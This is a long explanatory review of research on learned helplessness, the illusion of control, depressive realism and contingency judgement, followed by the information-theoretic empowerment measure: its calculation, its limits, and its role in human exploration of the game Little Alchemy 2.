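In all these models, agents become passive because they conclude that they lack control. Maier and Seligman gave up this explanation of the animal experiments in 2016. According to later research reviewed by Baratta and colleagues, prolonged shock by itself makes rats passive and fearful, by strongly activating neurons that release serotonin in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. Rats instead learn that they do have control. The medial prefrontal cortex detects that an action ends the shock, and then reduces the brainstem's response.

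Experimenters can prevent the usual effects of inescapable shock by inhibiting these neurons, either during the shocks or during the later test. They can also produce the same effects in rats that have received no shocks by activating the neurons with a drug. This second result is the hardest to explain by a learned belief, because the rats have had no experience from which to conclude that they lack control. Helplessness in animals also wears off within two or three days, about as long as the neurons stay oversensitive. There is no obvious reason for a belief to fade in that time.

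Giving animals a low belief in control from the start does not fix the problem with the Bayesian model. It would explain why animals with inescapable shocks stay passive, since they have seen nothing to change that belief, and why animals with escapable shocks learn that acting works. But the third group in the original experiment, which received no shocks, should start with the same low belief, and these animals learn to escape without difficulty.

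A different starting prior is therefore not enough, and the model also needs a passive response that does not come from the belief. Weighing Pavlovian against instrumental responses offers a way to add one. If prolonged shock provokes passivity as a reflex, and a high estimate of control reduces the weight of that reflex, the model reproduces the behaviour of all three groups. The animals without shocks have no reflex to overcome, those with escapable shocks have learned to overcome it, and their partners have not. The model also explains immunization, because animals that have had control before bring a higher estimate to the next series of shocks. Reflexes of this kind are familiar from other research. *Safety out of control* describes Robert Bolles's argument that animals learn to avoid danger quickly when the required response matches an innate defence, and struggle otherwise.

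*Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a commentary on the revision, argues that the evidence for it is still insufficient. Another limitation is that most of the work on these brain circuits used male rats. People can also become less active after losing control in situations far milder than prolonged shock. In *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, Hew and Bramley had 93 people move sliders to keep another slider within a target range. Participants lost a point for each move and earned five for each step within the range. Those who had practised with sliders that responded weakly and erratically later made about 4.6 fewer moves per round, even though everyone's sliders then worked equally well.

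It is less clear that a belief about control produced this difference. People's ratings of control did not help predict how many moves they made. People could also stop exploring because it is rarely rewarded, so rewards may matter more than control. *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence* (Teodorescu and Erev, 2014) tested these explanations against each other and found that the frequency of rewards mattered more. Hew and Bramley, however, found no effect from widening the target range, which makes rewards easier to get. Their experiment also had no neutral group, like Ligneul's stress experiment, so good control may have made people more active instead of poor control making them passive.

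### Sense of control and stress

Fielder, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sense of control buffers against stress*, compared high control with a neutral condition. Participants pressed a key to stop a spinning wheel in the right place. Every wheel responded to the key, but some were harder to stop correctly because they spun faster, slowed more gradually or had a smaller target. In two studies, with 473 and 201 players, those with a weaker sense of control were more stressed, even after accounting for how difficult they found the game and how often they won.

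In the second study, 201 people played a version of the game that made them feel highly in control, while another 94 watched calming videos. The experimenters then told everyone to expect another task, either a stressful social test or a milder exercise about a recipe. Stress ratings rose by an average of 12.8 points among the players and 20.6 among the video watchers. When participants learned that they wouldn't have to do the task, the players' ratings also fell further (by 20.0 points, compared with 13.9).

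These are ratings of how stressed people felt, and the body's stress response may follow a different pattern. In the rat experiments that Baratta and colleagues review, escapable shocks raised stress hormones as much as inescapable ones did.

The players had also been more active than the people watching videos, and they had won money by succeeding at something. Either difference could have made them calmer, even if control had no effect. The original dog experiment dealt with this problem by pairing each dog that had control with one that received the same shocks but had no control. The equivalent here would be a person who wins as often as a player but whose key does nothing. That person might still feel in control, if winning alone produces that feeling.

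## Contingency judgement, the illusion of control and depressive realism

Simply winning seems to make people feel in control. To show this, psychologists needed a measure of actual control to compare with people's ratings. Many have used contingency, or ΔP (delta-P), which is the probability of an outcome given an action minus its probability without that action.

### Calculating delta-P

To apply ΔP to the four rooms, we can take food as the outcome and treat a right press as the absence of a left press. Every trial then belongs in one of four cells:

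| | Food | No food |
|---|---|---|
| Left | a | b |
| Right (no left press) | c | d |

ΔP = p(food | left) − p(food | no left) = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

Suppose someone in the Noisy room presses each button 50 times and the results match the odds exactly. Then a is 40, b is 10, c is 10 and d is 40, so ΔP is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The Sorted room has a ΔP of 1 − 0 = 1. The Shuffled room (0.5 − 0.5) and the Same room (1 − 1) both have a ΔP of 0.

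The division matters because raw counts can suggest a connection that isn't there. Suppose food follows 8 of 10 left presses and 4 of 5 right presses. Nine trials fit the idea that left brings food (8 left presses with food and 1 right press without it), and only six go against it. Yet food followed 80% of presses on either button, so ΔP is 0.

ΔP is a narrow measure because it covers only one action and one outcome. If left brings food or water with equal chances, and right brings food or a blanket with equal chances, ΔP for food is 0 even though the choice determines whether the other possible outcome is water or a blanket. When there are more than two actions, ΔP for one of them also depends on how often the person takes each of the others. Suppose two buttons always bring food and a third always brings water. For the first food button, ΔP is 0.5 if the person, when not pressing it, presses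 the other two equally often, but 0 if they press only the other food button.

### Ratings that follow success

Jenkins and Ward (1965), in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, used ΔP to test how well people judge their control. They worked with 23 pairs of employees of a telephone company. In each pair, one person pressed one of two buttons on every trial and the other watched on a separate display. After each of five problems, which had 60 trials each, both rated the presser's control from 0 to 100. Ten pairs had the aim of making a "score" light appear as often as possible. The ratings of the ten people who pressed were as follows:

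| Chance of scoring, one button / other button | ΔP | Median rating of control |
|---|---|---|
| 13% / 13% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 20 |
| 80% / 80% | 0 | 72.5 |
| 80% / 50% | 0.3 | 55 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.6 | 55 |

The highest rating went to a problem in which the buttons made no difference but the light came on most of the time. Across all 46 people, ratings correlated with the number of successes at 0.70. Once Jenkins and Ward took successes into account, ratings were not significantly related to contingency. The people who only watched gave much the same ratings as those who pressed the buttons.

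In the other 13 pairs, the presser announced on each trial which of two symbols they were trying to produce, instead of trying to earn a score. In one problem, one symbol appeared on 52 of the 60 trials whatever the pressers did. They announced that symbol on about 43 trials, and so got the symbol they had announced 39 times on average. Their median rating of control was 55. They seem to have mistaken successful prediction for control.

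People may understand "control" to mean getting what they want, so Jenkins and Ward asked another 32 people how often they could produce an outcome if they tried. Half of them also estimated how often they could produce the opposite outcome, and the other half estimated how often someone pressing at random would get the original one. These estimates should have revealed any accurate knowledge hidden by the wording, but they too were unrelated to the real contingencies.

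### Choosing a lottery ticket

Ellen Langer named this kind of error in *The Illusion of Control* (1975) and defined it as expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds warrant. She proposed that people become overconfident when a game of chance resembles a game of skill, for example because it involves competition or choice.

The best-known test of the illusion of control was a lottery among office workers. As Clark and Wohl (2021) describe it, tickets cost $1 and carried pictures of football players. Twenty-seven people picked their ticket from an array, and 26 others received a ticket matching one that someone had picked. Before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

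A price is only indirect evidence of what someone believes about their chances. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) looked for an effect of choice in 17 experiments with 10,825 people and did not find one. In the last experiment, a $1 prize was equally likely to be in any of three boxes, and participants estimated each box's chance. Monson, James and colleagues (2024) report in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* that 19% of people who had chosen a box gave unequal chances, compared with 36% of those who had received one at random. When Monson and colleagues repeated this experiment with 3,064 people, the percentages in the two groups were almost identical (22.0% and 22.2%). Unequal estimates were more common among people with gambling problems and among those who believed in fate or astrology.

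These experiments make it doubtful that choosing, by itself, makes people think they are more likely to win. They don't rule out every illusion of control, because participants knew that the boxes had equal chances and they had only one try each, whereas Jenkins and Ward's participants had to work out the odds from 60 trials.

### Depressed students and the light

In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson used a similar task to test the theory of learned helplessness, which predicted that depressed people would underrate their control. On each trial, students decided whether to press a button, and a light then came on or stayed off. Afterwards they rated their control over the light. When the button had no effect on the light, non-depressed students thought they had some control, especially if the light came on often. Mildly depressed students gave more accurate ratings. Psychologists called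 this result "depressive realism".

Depressive realism may arise because depressed people act less often. In the first study of *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* (Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, 2012), 49 students tried to make a flash reappear by pressing the space bar. The flash returned after one second, which the instructions described as a success, on 38 of the 50 trials, and after five seconds on the rest. This schedule was fixed in advance, so pressing had no effect. Students nevertheless rated their control at 37 out of 100 on average. Those with more depressive symptoms pressed less often and gave somewhat lower ratings (p = 0.057). When the analysis accounted for how often students pressed, symptoms no longer predicted ratings.

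We can see why frequent pressing makes it hard to detect a lack of control by comparing two people over 40 trials. For both, the light comes on three-quarters of the time, whether or not they press.

| | Press, light | Press, no light | No press, light | No press, no light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses on 36 trials | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Presses on 20 trials | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

ΔP is 0 in both rows, but the first person has only four trials without a press. If the light happens to come on in two of them, ΔP appears to be 0.25. The chance of an apparent ΔP at least that high is 26%, assuming the light still follows 27 of the 36 presses. For the second person to see a ΔP that high, the light would have to stay off in at least half of the 20 trials without a press, and the chance of that is 1.4%.

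Chance can also make the estimate too low. The light has a 32% chance of coming on in all four of the first person's trials without a press, which would make ΔP −0.25. Having too few such trials therefore makes an estimate unreliable but doesn't bias it upwards. Blanco and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their control because they give most weight to trials where the press and the desired outcome coincide. The first person has 27 of these trials and the second has 15.

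In a second study with 198 internet users, Blanco and colleagues told some participants to press often and others to press on half the trials. Under these instructions, depressive symptoms were unrelated to ratings of control, as expected if depression weakens the illusion by making people less active. The study gives weaker evidence that pressing more strengthens the illusion. The groups pressed on 65% and 48% of trials, but their average ratings (30.5 and 26.1) were too close to show that the instructions changed the illusion. Individuals who pressed more gave higher ratings, but they may have pressed more because they already believed they had control.

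Long gaps between trials may inflate ratings in another way. Suppose the second person in the table also notices 40 moments between trials when nobody presses and no light appears. If they count these as trials without a press, the light seems to come on in only 15 of 60 such trials, or 25%, and ΔP appears to be 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. *Depressive Realism and Outcome Density Bias in Contingency Judgments* (Msetfi, Murphy and colleagues, 2005) found that depressive realism depended on the length of the gaps. Depressed people may take less notice of the gaps, which would make their ratings more accurate even if they reasoned no better.

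### Testing depressive realism again

Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, tested the claim in a preregistered study of 246 online workers and 134 students. According to HealthDay (2022), participants decided in each of 40 rounds whether to press a button, then rated their control. Dev and colleagues found no evidence that people with more depressive symptoms were less prone to an illusion of control, or to overconfidence in a separate task.

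Alloy disputed that this was a direct replication. In an interview published in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, Alloy pointed out that Dev's team had repeated only the second of the four original experiments and had asked about control throughout the task instead of only at the end. More seriously, the non-depressed participants showed no illusion of control, which left no error for the depressed participants to avoid.

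This objection doesn't apply to *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample*, which compared 28 clinically depressed people with 39 others. The experiment produced a clear illusion of control, but depressed participants were no more realistic than the others, even after the experimenters encouraged them to dwell on their mood. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* found that patients rated their control lower in general. Someone who always gives low ratings will look accurate when they have no control, but will be wrong when they have some.

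Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are consistent with a narrower form of depressive realism, limited to judgements of contingency. An early one covering 75 studies found only a small overall effect, and both depressed and non-depressed people were too optimistic on average. *Les jugements de contingence chez les individus dépressifs et non dépressifs* (Bujold, Henry and colleagues, 2018) considered only judgements of contingency and found, across 16 studies with 1,167 participants, that depressed people were more accurate.

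The largest meta-analysis, Yeung, Lam and Chan's *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (2026), combined 151 samples with 33,043 participants. Overall, depressed people were slightly less accurate (an effect of 0.09 standard deviations). Realism was more likely in tasks about control or contingency, while severe clinical depression tended to go with distorted judgement. So the general claim that depressed people see the world more accurately looks wrong, but mildly depressed people might still be less inclined to overrate their control in tasks like Alloy and Abramson's. Much of the evidence for this possibility comes from experiments that predate preregistration, and Dev and colleagues did not find the effect in a task of this kind.

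### When an illusion is reasonable

People can overestimate their control without reasoning badly. Harris and Osman (2012), in *The illusion of control*, argue that past experience gives people reason to suspect that their actions matter, and that a rational person will carry some of this expectation into a game of chance.

For example, someone who knows that most buttons do something might start out 80% confident that a new button affects a light. If it does, the light comes on 75% of the time after a press and 25% of the time otherwise. If it doesn't, the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not they press. As long as the person presses on every trial, the light comes on 75% of the time either way, so their confidence should stay at 80% however many trials they see.

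They learn something only when they don't press the button. Suppose they refrain four times and the light comes on three times. Each time the light comes on, the odds that the button works are divided by 3, and the one time it stays off, they are multiplied by 3. The odds fall from 4:1 to 4:9, which leaves a 31% chance that the button works. A rating of zero would still be too low, because ΔP is 0.5 if the button works, and 31% of 0.5 is about 0.15.

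Some mistakes can also lose more points than others. If pressing deducts 1 point and a working button would add 10, pressing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the button works exceeds 10%. Someone who puts that chance at 31% and presses may look deluded to an experimenter who knows the button is disconnected. However, this argument justifies only the pressing and not a high rating, because a person could press for the 10 points and still accurately report that the button probably does nothing.

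*Optimal Illusion of Control and Related Perception Biases* (Gossner and Steiner, 2016) shows mathematically that when people can't retain everything they know until they have to decide, the best available pattern of perceptual errors can include an illusion of control. *Can Conjugate Prior Probability Explain the Illusion of Control?* (Czupryna, Kubińska and Markiewicz, 2018) reports evidence that the illusion has both a reasonable source, people's initial assumptions about how much control they have, and an unreasonable one, emotional involvement that biases how they revise those assumptions.

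### Underestimating control

Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, found that people with a great deal of control underestimated it. According to Collins (2016), in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, participants' estimates in that study were too high when they had 0% or 15% control, too low at 85%, and accurate at 100%. These results conflict with the explanation that people overestimate control because failing to notice it is harmful, since that explanation predicts overestimation at every level of control.

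Imperfect information can explain why people overestimate low control and underestimate high control. Moore and Healy make this argument about overconfidence in general in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Suppose people begin with a guess of 50% control and give it the same weight as what they observe. They will estimate 15% control as 32.5% and 85% as 67.5%. Someone with complete control sees no exceptions, which may be why people abandon their initial guess in that case. Ratings also cannot go below zero, so any error about a complete lack of control has to be an overestimate.

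This is still a Bayesian explanation, but it requires a moderate starting belief. Someone who began at 80% and gave that belief and the evidence equal weight would estimate 85% control as 82.5%, which is only a slight underestimate.

There are doubts about the data in Gino's paper. The website Many Co-Authors, where Gino's collaborators record the origin of their joint data, was set up after allegations of data falsification in other papers, which Gino denies. Don Moore states there that Gino handled all the data files and that he never had access to the raw data. He also reports that a preregistered replication of the second of the three studies largely reproduced its results. In an independent dissertation, Cobbs found the same pattern, with people overestimating control when it was low and underestimating it when it was high.

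Drift towards the middle can't explain every result, though. Jenkins and Ward's participants gave a median rating of 0 when the light rarely came on and 72.5 when it usually did, although they had no control in either case. Uncertainty alone would have pushed both ratings towards the middle. People appear to judge their control partly by how often they succeed, and Cobbs's participants did so too.

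### Misjudging control and wanting it

Explanations based on uncertainty or reliance on success don't assume that people want control. Jenkins and Ward's spectators made the same mistakes as the people pressing the buttons, whereas a wish for control should have inflated people's ratings of their own control more than their ratings of someone else's. People also underestimate their control when they have a lot of it, which would be odd if they liked to believe they were in control. Emotional involvement may still contribute to inflated ratings, as Czupryna and colleagues suggest, but inflated ratings are poor evidence that it does.

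Langer's lottery may be more informative about value than about belief. If choosing didn't make the office workers think they were more likely to win, they must have had another reason to ask for more money. Their prices don't show whether they enjoyed having chosen, had picked a player they liked, or feared selling the winning ticket.

The experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues separated a preference for choosing from inflated expectations of success. Participants would forgo £3.15 to make the choice themselves, and correcting for overconfidence reduced this by only 65 pence, so mistaken beliefs about success account for about a fifth of the amount.

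## Empowerment as a measure of control

ΔP covers only one action and one outcome, so it doesn't measure how much control someone has over a room with ten buttons, or over where they will be after a series of moves. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed a measure that covers any number of actions and outcomes. They treat acting as sending a message. The agent's actions are the signal, its surroundings are the channel, and what it senses afterwards is what arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later state, where capacity is the most information the channel can carry.

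### The definition

For an agent that takes n actions in a row, the formula is:

empowerment = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) × p(s′ | a) × log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)]

Here a is a sequence of n actions, such as "left, left, up", and s′ is the state that the agent senses after the last one. The agent chooses the sequence with probability p(a), and the sequence leads to the state with probability p(s′ | a). The probability of the state, p(s′), is the average of p(s′ | a) over all sequences, weighted by p(a). The sum covers every pair of sequence and state, and it equals the mutual information between actions and outcome. "Max over p(a)" means the highest value of this sum across all ways of assigning probabilities to the sequences.

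In the Noisy room, with one press and each button equally likely, food and water each have an overall probability of 0.5. A left press followed by food adds 0.5 × 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.271 to the sum, and a left press followed by water adds 0.5 × 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = −0.132. The right button adds the same two numbers, so the total is 2 × (0.271 − 0.132) = 0.28 bits, as before. Pressing the buttons with unequal probabilities gives a lower total, for example 0.10 bits if the agent presses left 90% of the time.

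Pressing each button half the time is also the best choice in the Sorted room, and no choice does better than 0 in the other two:

| Room | Uncertainty about the outcome | Uncertainty left after seeing the press | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Shuffled | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |

The maximum makes empowerment depend on the room rather than the agent's habits, since someone who always presses left in the Sorted room could still get water whenever they liked. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call the maximum a device for scoring a state. It isn't a prediction of what anyone will do. An agent that seeks empowerment scores the states it could move to and heads for the one with the highest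 score, rather than pressing buttons at random.

The original definition also assumes that the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, so it can leave out control that depends on reacting. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the wires in the Sorted room are swapped, and a light then shows which way round they are. Someone who had to choose their press before the toss would have 0 bits of empowerment, while someone who could look at the light first would have 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of empowerment that allows such reactions.

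### How far ahead the agent looks

When the result of every action is certain, empowerment simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*. Each doubling of that number adds 1 bit.

One example is a maze with a straight corridor of nine squares, plus one square above the second square and another below it. The second square is a crossing with four neighbours. On each step, an agent can move to a neighbouring square or stay where it is.

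| Steps (n) | Crossing (2nd square) | Middle (5th square) | Dead end (9th square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 squares, 2.32 bits | 3 squares, 1.58 bits | 2 squares, 1 bit |
| 2 | 6 squares, 2.58 bits | 5 squares, 2.32 bits | 3 squares, 1.58 bits |
| 4 | 8 squares, 3 bits | 11 squares, 3.46 bits | 5 squares, 2.32 bits |
| 8 | 11 squares, 3.46 bits | 11 squares, 3.46 bits | 11 squares, 3.46 bits |

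The middle has higher empowerment than the dead end at every horizon up to four steps. The crossing has higher empowerment than the middle at one or two steps but lower at four, because its extra neighbours don't lead any further. At eight steps the agent can reach the whole maze from anywhere, so every square has the same empowerment and the measure no longer gives the agent a reason to move. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an all-powerful agent sees no difference between places.

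Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, calculated empowerment for a maze of 100 squares. In five steps, an agent could reach 11 squares from the worst position and 46 from the best. Squares with high empowerment over ten steps also tended to have a short average distance to all the others, so a calculation over a few steps gave some information about the whole maze. This works only if the rest of the world resembles the part within reach of those steps, because an agent that looks five steps ahead would miss a door six steps away.

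Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. On an open grid, an agent can reach 61 squares in five steps, which gives it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push, and empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could end up on the same square with the box in different places. When the agent couldn't sense the box, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere.

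### Calculating empowerment

If results are uncertain, counting reachable states isn't enough, and someone has to find the best way of choosing among the sequences. The usual method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts by making all sequences equally likely and gives each one a score:

score(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) × log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)]

The score is high if the sequence reliably leads to states that other sequences rarely produce. The algorithm multiplies each sequence's probability by 2 to the power of its score, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and repeats until they settle.

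Suppose the Sorted room gets a third button that delivers food or water at random. Each button starts with a probability of one third. The left and right buttons both score log₂(1/0.5) = 1, and the random button scores log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0. The algorithm therefore doubles the weights of the first two, and the probabilities become 40%, 40% and 20%. Two more rounds reduce the random button's probability to 11% and then 6%. Over the three rounds, the mutual information rises from 0.67 bits to 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94, approaching 1 bit, the empowerment of the original room. Adding an unreliable button does not reduce empowerment, because the agent can choose not to press it.

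This method soon becomes too slow. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of actions. With five actions, there are 3,125 five-step sequences and almost 10 million ten-step sequences. The number of states can be even larger. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions.

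Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid listing all the possibilities by working backwards. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much the outcome reveals about the actions. They train a neural network, called a decoder, to look at the starting state and the final state and guess which actions came between them. This gives a lower bound:

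empowerment ≥ H(actions) + average of log₂ q(actions | start, end)

Here q is the probability that the decoder gives to the actions actually taken. Suppose again that someone presses each button in the Noisy room half the time, so that H is 1 bit. Then 80% of food deliveries follow a left press. A decoder that gives left a probability of 0.8 after food, and right the same after water, has an average log of −0.72, so the bound equals the true value of 0.28 bits. A poorer decoder that uses 0.6 has an average of −0.85 and a bound of 0.15 bits. Training the decoder raises the bound towards the true value. The method alternates between training the decoder and training a second network, which adjusts how often the agent chooses each sequence.

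Mohamed and Rezende compared their method with the exact calculation in mazes of up to 400 positions. The network received only images of the mazes, but its estimates correlated almost perfectly with the exact values. Both methods gave the highest scores to the centre of a large room, the centre of a cross-shaped room and the area near the doors between two joined rooms. The method also worked in worlds too large for the exact calculation. In one of these, the agent built a wall to keep out flowing lava, although it received no reward for surviving.

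More recent work has moved to harder environments, where the 2015 method does poorly. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a set of skills whose results a decoder can tell apart, and a separate policy that seeks out states where those skills produce the most distinguishable results. They placed a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball, and counted only the ball's position as an outcome. Agents trained with the 2015 method mostly stayed where they were, while agents trained with the new method learned to walk to the ball, where they could kick it in many directions. In Crafter, a survival game, the new agents gathered materials and made tools without any reward for doing so, and unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per attempt.

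### Entropy, novelty and empowerment

Researchers have also proposed entropy as a measure to motivate agents that have no external reward. It favours places where many different things happen. But in the table of rooms, the Shuffled room has as much outcome entropy as the Sorted room. Empowerment subtracts the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the action, so it counts only variety that the agent can produce reliably. Belikov (2026) notes in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that nothing remains to subtract when every action has only one possible result. Empowerment is then the highest outcome entropy that the agent can create.

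*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) defines a state's novelty as the negative logarithm of its share of all visits so far, so rarely visited states score higher. A state with a quarter of the visits scores 2 bits, and one with a sixty-fourth scores 6. Novelty therefore falls as the agent keeps returning to a state, whereas the Sorted room offers 1 bit of empowerment on every visit. A new room with disconnected buttons is novel but has no empowerment. Salge and colleagues accept that empowerment is a poor guide to exploration, because an agent with many options in its current state has no reason to look elsewhere.

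An agent that seeks novelty or surprise can get stuck in front of a television showing static, since the next pattern is always new. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent can switch on with a remote control. We can calculate the empowerment in each case by supposing that the static has 1,024 equally likely patterns. If the television is always on, the outcome has 10 bits of entropy but the agent has no empowerment. With a remote control, the agent can choose between static and a blank screen, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment however many patterns there are. A remote control that could reliably select any one of 1,024 pictures would give it 10 bits, even if all the pictures were equally dull.

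### Outcomes that don't matter

That last case is a problem for using empowerment to judge what is worth having. A room with 1,000 buttons, each delivering a grain of sand with a unique shape, would have an empowerment of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. That is ten times the empowerment of the Sorted room, but anyone who needed food or water would still be better off in the Sorted room.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the same mistake can mislead a machine that tries to help someone by raising their empowerment. In their example, a person has one of four goals and three steps in which to reach it. A robot can either let them reach any of the goals or block all four and give them seven switches unrelated to the goals. The person can flip one switch or none on each step, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With the goals available, the person can reach one of four goals at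 one of three times, or none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. The robot therefore chooses the switches. It would make the same choice if it counted only final states, as Klyubin and colleagues do, because the switches give 6 bits and the goals 2.32. Adding more switches can make the gap arbitrarily large.

One reply is that an agent should count only outcomes that matter to it. An agent that couldn't tell the grains of sand apart would have no empowerment in that room, and evolution may have given animals senses that mostly register useful differences. Ji and colleagues took this approach in Crafter by counting only the contents of the agent's inventory. But someone then has to decide which outcomes matter, so the calculation depends on a judgement of worth. The original definition requires no such judgement. Klyubin and colleagues say that an animal able to produce a flash of light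 in the dark has more empowerment if it can see the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

Empowerment counts harmful outcomes in the same way as helpful ones. Adding to the Sorted room a button that gives the agent a painful shock raises the room's empowerment from 1 bit to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, as would a button that delivers a blanket. The agent doesn't have to press the shock button, so the extra option may do no damage. But if the shock leaves the agent's later options unchanged, empowerment gives it no reason to avoid pressing it. Ji and colleagues left health out of the outcomes they counted because full control over health would include the ability to lower it.

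A dead agent's actions make no difference, so its empowerment is zero. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that an agent seeking empowerment should therefore avoid death and anything else that narrows its future options. Seeking empowerment protects the agent only from harms that reduce its options, and it doesn't protect anyone else unless their survival affects what the agent can do.

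Empowerment can also undervalue a state that is safe but dull. The Same room gives a hungry agent food on every press but has an empowerment of 0, while the Noisy room has 0.28 bits and gives food on at most 80% of presses. An agent guided by empowerment alone would choose the Noisy room and go hungry more often. A patient under anaesthetic also scores 0 over any horizon shorter than the operation, the same as a dead person. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek a desirable state that offers few options.

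Klyubin and colleagues recommended keeping one's options open only when everything else is equal, as a rule of thumb for an agent that doesn't know what to do. The four rooms meet this condition when food and water are equally valuable, so empowerment could still explain why someone would prefer the Sorted room. When the rooms also differ in reward, the agent has to weigh control against reward, and the definition of empowerment doesn't specify how much food a bit of control is worth.

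## Empowerment in human exploration and play

People explore games, toys and unfamiliar places even when they get no reward for it. If they seek empowerment, they should favour actions that let them do more afterwards. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, using records from the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with four elements (water, fire, earth and air) and combine them two at a time. Fire and water make steam, for example, which players can then use in further combinations. The game has 720 elements to discover but gives no reward for discovering them. Only about 1.3% of the possible pairs make anything, so players need a way to choose what to try.

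The records cover 29,493 people and about 4.7 million attempts. On average, players tried 158 combinations and ended with 51 of the 720 elements, though nine players found them all.

### Predicting what an element leads to

Brändle and colleagues score each element by the number of different elements it can help make. Human scores 83 because it leads to love, ninja, hacker and many others. Alien scores 1 because it leads only to a UFO. Life and clay make human, while life and space make alien, so combining life with clay is more empowering.

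Players don't know these numbers, so the researchers had to approximate what a player might guess. They trained two neural networks on parts of the game's list of combinations, using information about how each element's name appears in Wikipedia articles. The first network predicts whether a pair will make anything, and the second predicts what it will make. The score for a pair is then:

predicted empowerment = p(success) × Σ p(element) × number of elements it leads to

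Suppose a pair of elements has an 80% chance of combining. If it does, there is a 90% chance that it makes "human", which leads to 83 other elements, and a 10% chance that it makes an element that leads to five others. The pair's score is 0.8 × (0.9 × 83 + 0.1 × 5) = 60.2.

The main alternative was a model in which players try elements they have rarely used. It gives each element an uncertainty score of √(log T / (t + 1)), where T is the number of attempts so far and t is the number of times the player has used that element. An unused element scores about three times as high as one used nine times. In other models, players favour recently used elements, or pairs that are likely to combine successfully, whatever the result.

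To compare the models, Brändle and colleagues took each pair that a player had tried and a random pair that the same player could have tried, and measured how well each score could be used to distinguish the two. A combination of empowerment (weight 0.38) and uncertainty (0.22) did best. Recent use had a much larger weight (1.76), partly because elements stay on the screen after a failed attempt, but including it barely changed the weight of empowerment.

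Predicted success is a more serious alternative explanation, because a pair that makes nothing can't empower anyone. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison, matching players' successful pairs with random successful pairs and their failed pairs with random failed ones. Empowerment then had a weight of only 0.08. This analysis used the game's true list of combinations instead of the networks' guesses, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 0.38. In another analysis, which included predicted success as a competing predictor, empowerment's weight was 0.12. Players seem to have cared about what an element would lead to, but much of empowerment's original advantage probably came from players choosing pairs that looked likely to work.

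Two other patterns suggest that players looked ahead. They tended to use a new element immediately if it led to many others, which simulated players choosing at random did not do. They were also more likely to keep playing after making such elements, whereas recent successes in general made them more likely to stop.

For an online experiment, the researchers built a smaller version called Tiny Alchemy, which 97 people played for 10 cents per discovery. Another 98 played Tiny Pixels, which had the same combinations but scrambled pictures and meaningless names such as "Flut" and "Nide". Empowerment had more weight than uncertainty in Tiny Alchemy (0.30 versus 0.09). In Tiny Pixels, the weight of uncertainty was the same as in Tiny Alchemy, but the weight of empowerment was slightly negative (−0.05). This shows that players use what they know about the world to guess what an element will lead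 to. Because players can't predict empowerment when names are meaningless, the result doesn't show that they lose interest in it.

### Empowerment or a forecast of discoveries

The score in these studies is the expected number of later discoveries, which is not strictly empowerment. Empowerment depends on the logarithm of the number of outcomes, and the two measures can rank choices differently.

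For example, suppose a player can already make 20 elements, and that none of the elements a new one leads to are among those 20. A safe pair is certain to make an element that leads to 10 more. A risky pair has a 20% chance of making human, which leads to 83 more, and otherwise makes nothing. The risky pair has the higher score, 0.2 × 83 = 16.6 compared with 10. The player's empowerment over one step is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible results of the next attempt, including the result that nothing new appears. After the safe pair there are 31 possible results, or 4.95 bits. After the risky pair there are 104 if it works (6.70 bits) and 21 if it doesn't (4.39 bits), an average of 4.85 bits. An agent seeking empowerment would therefore choose the safe pair.

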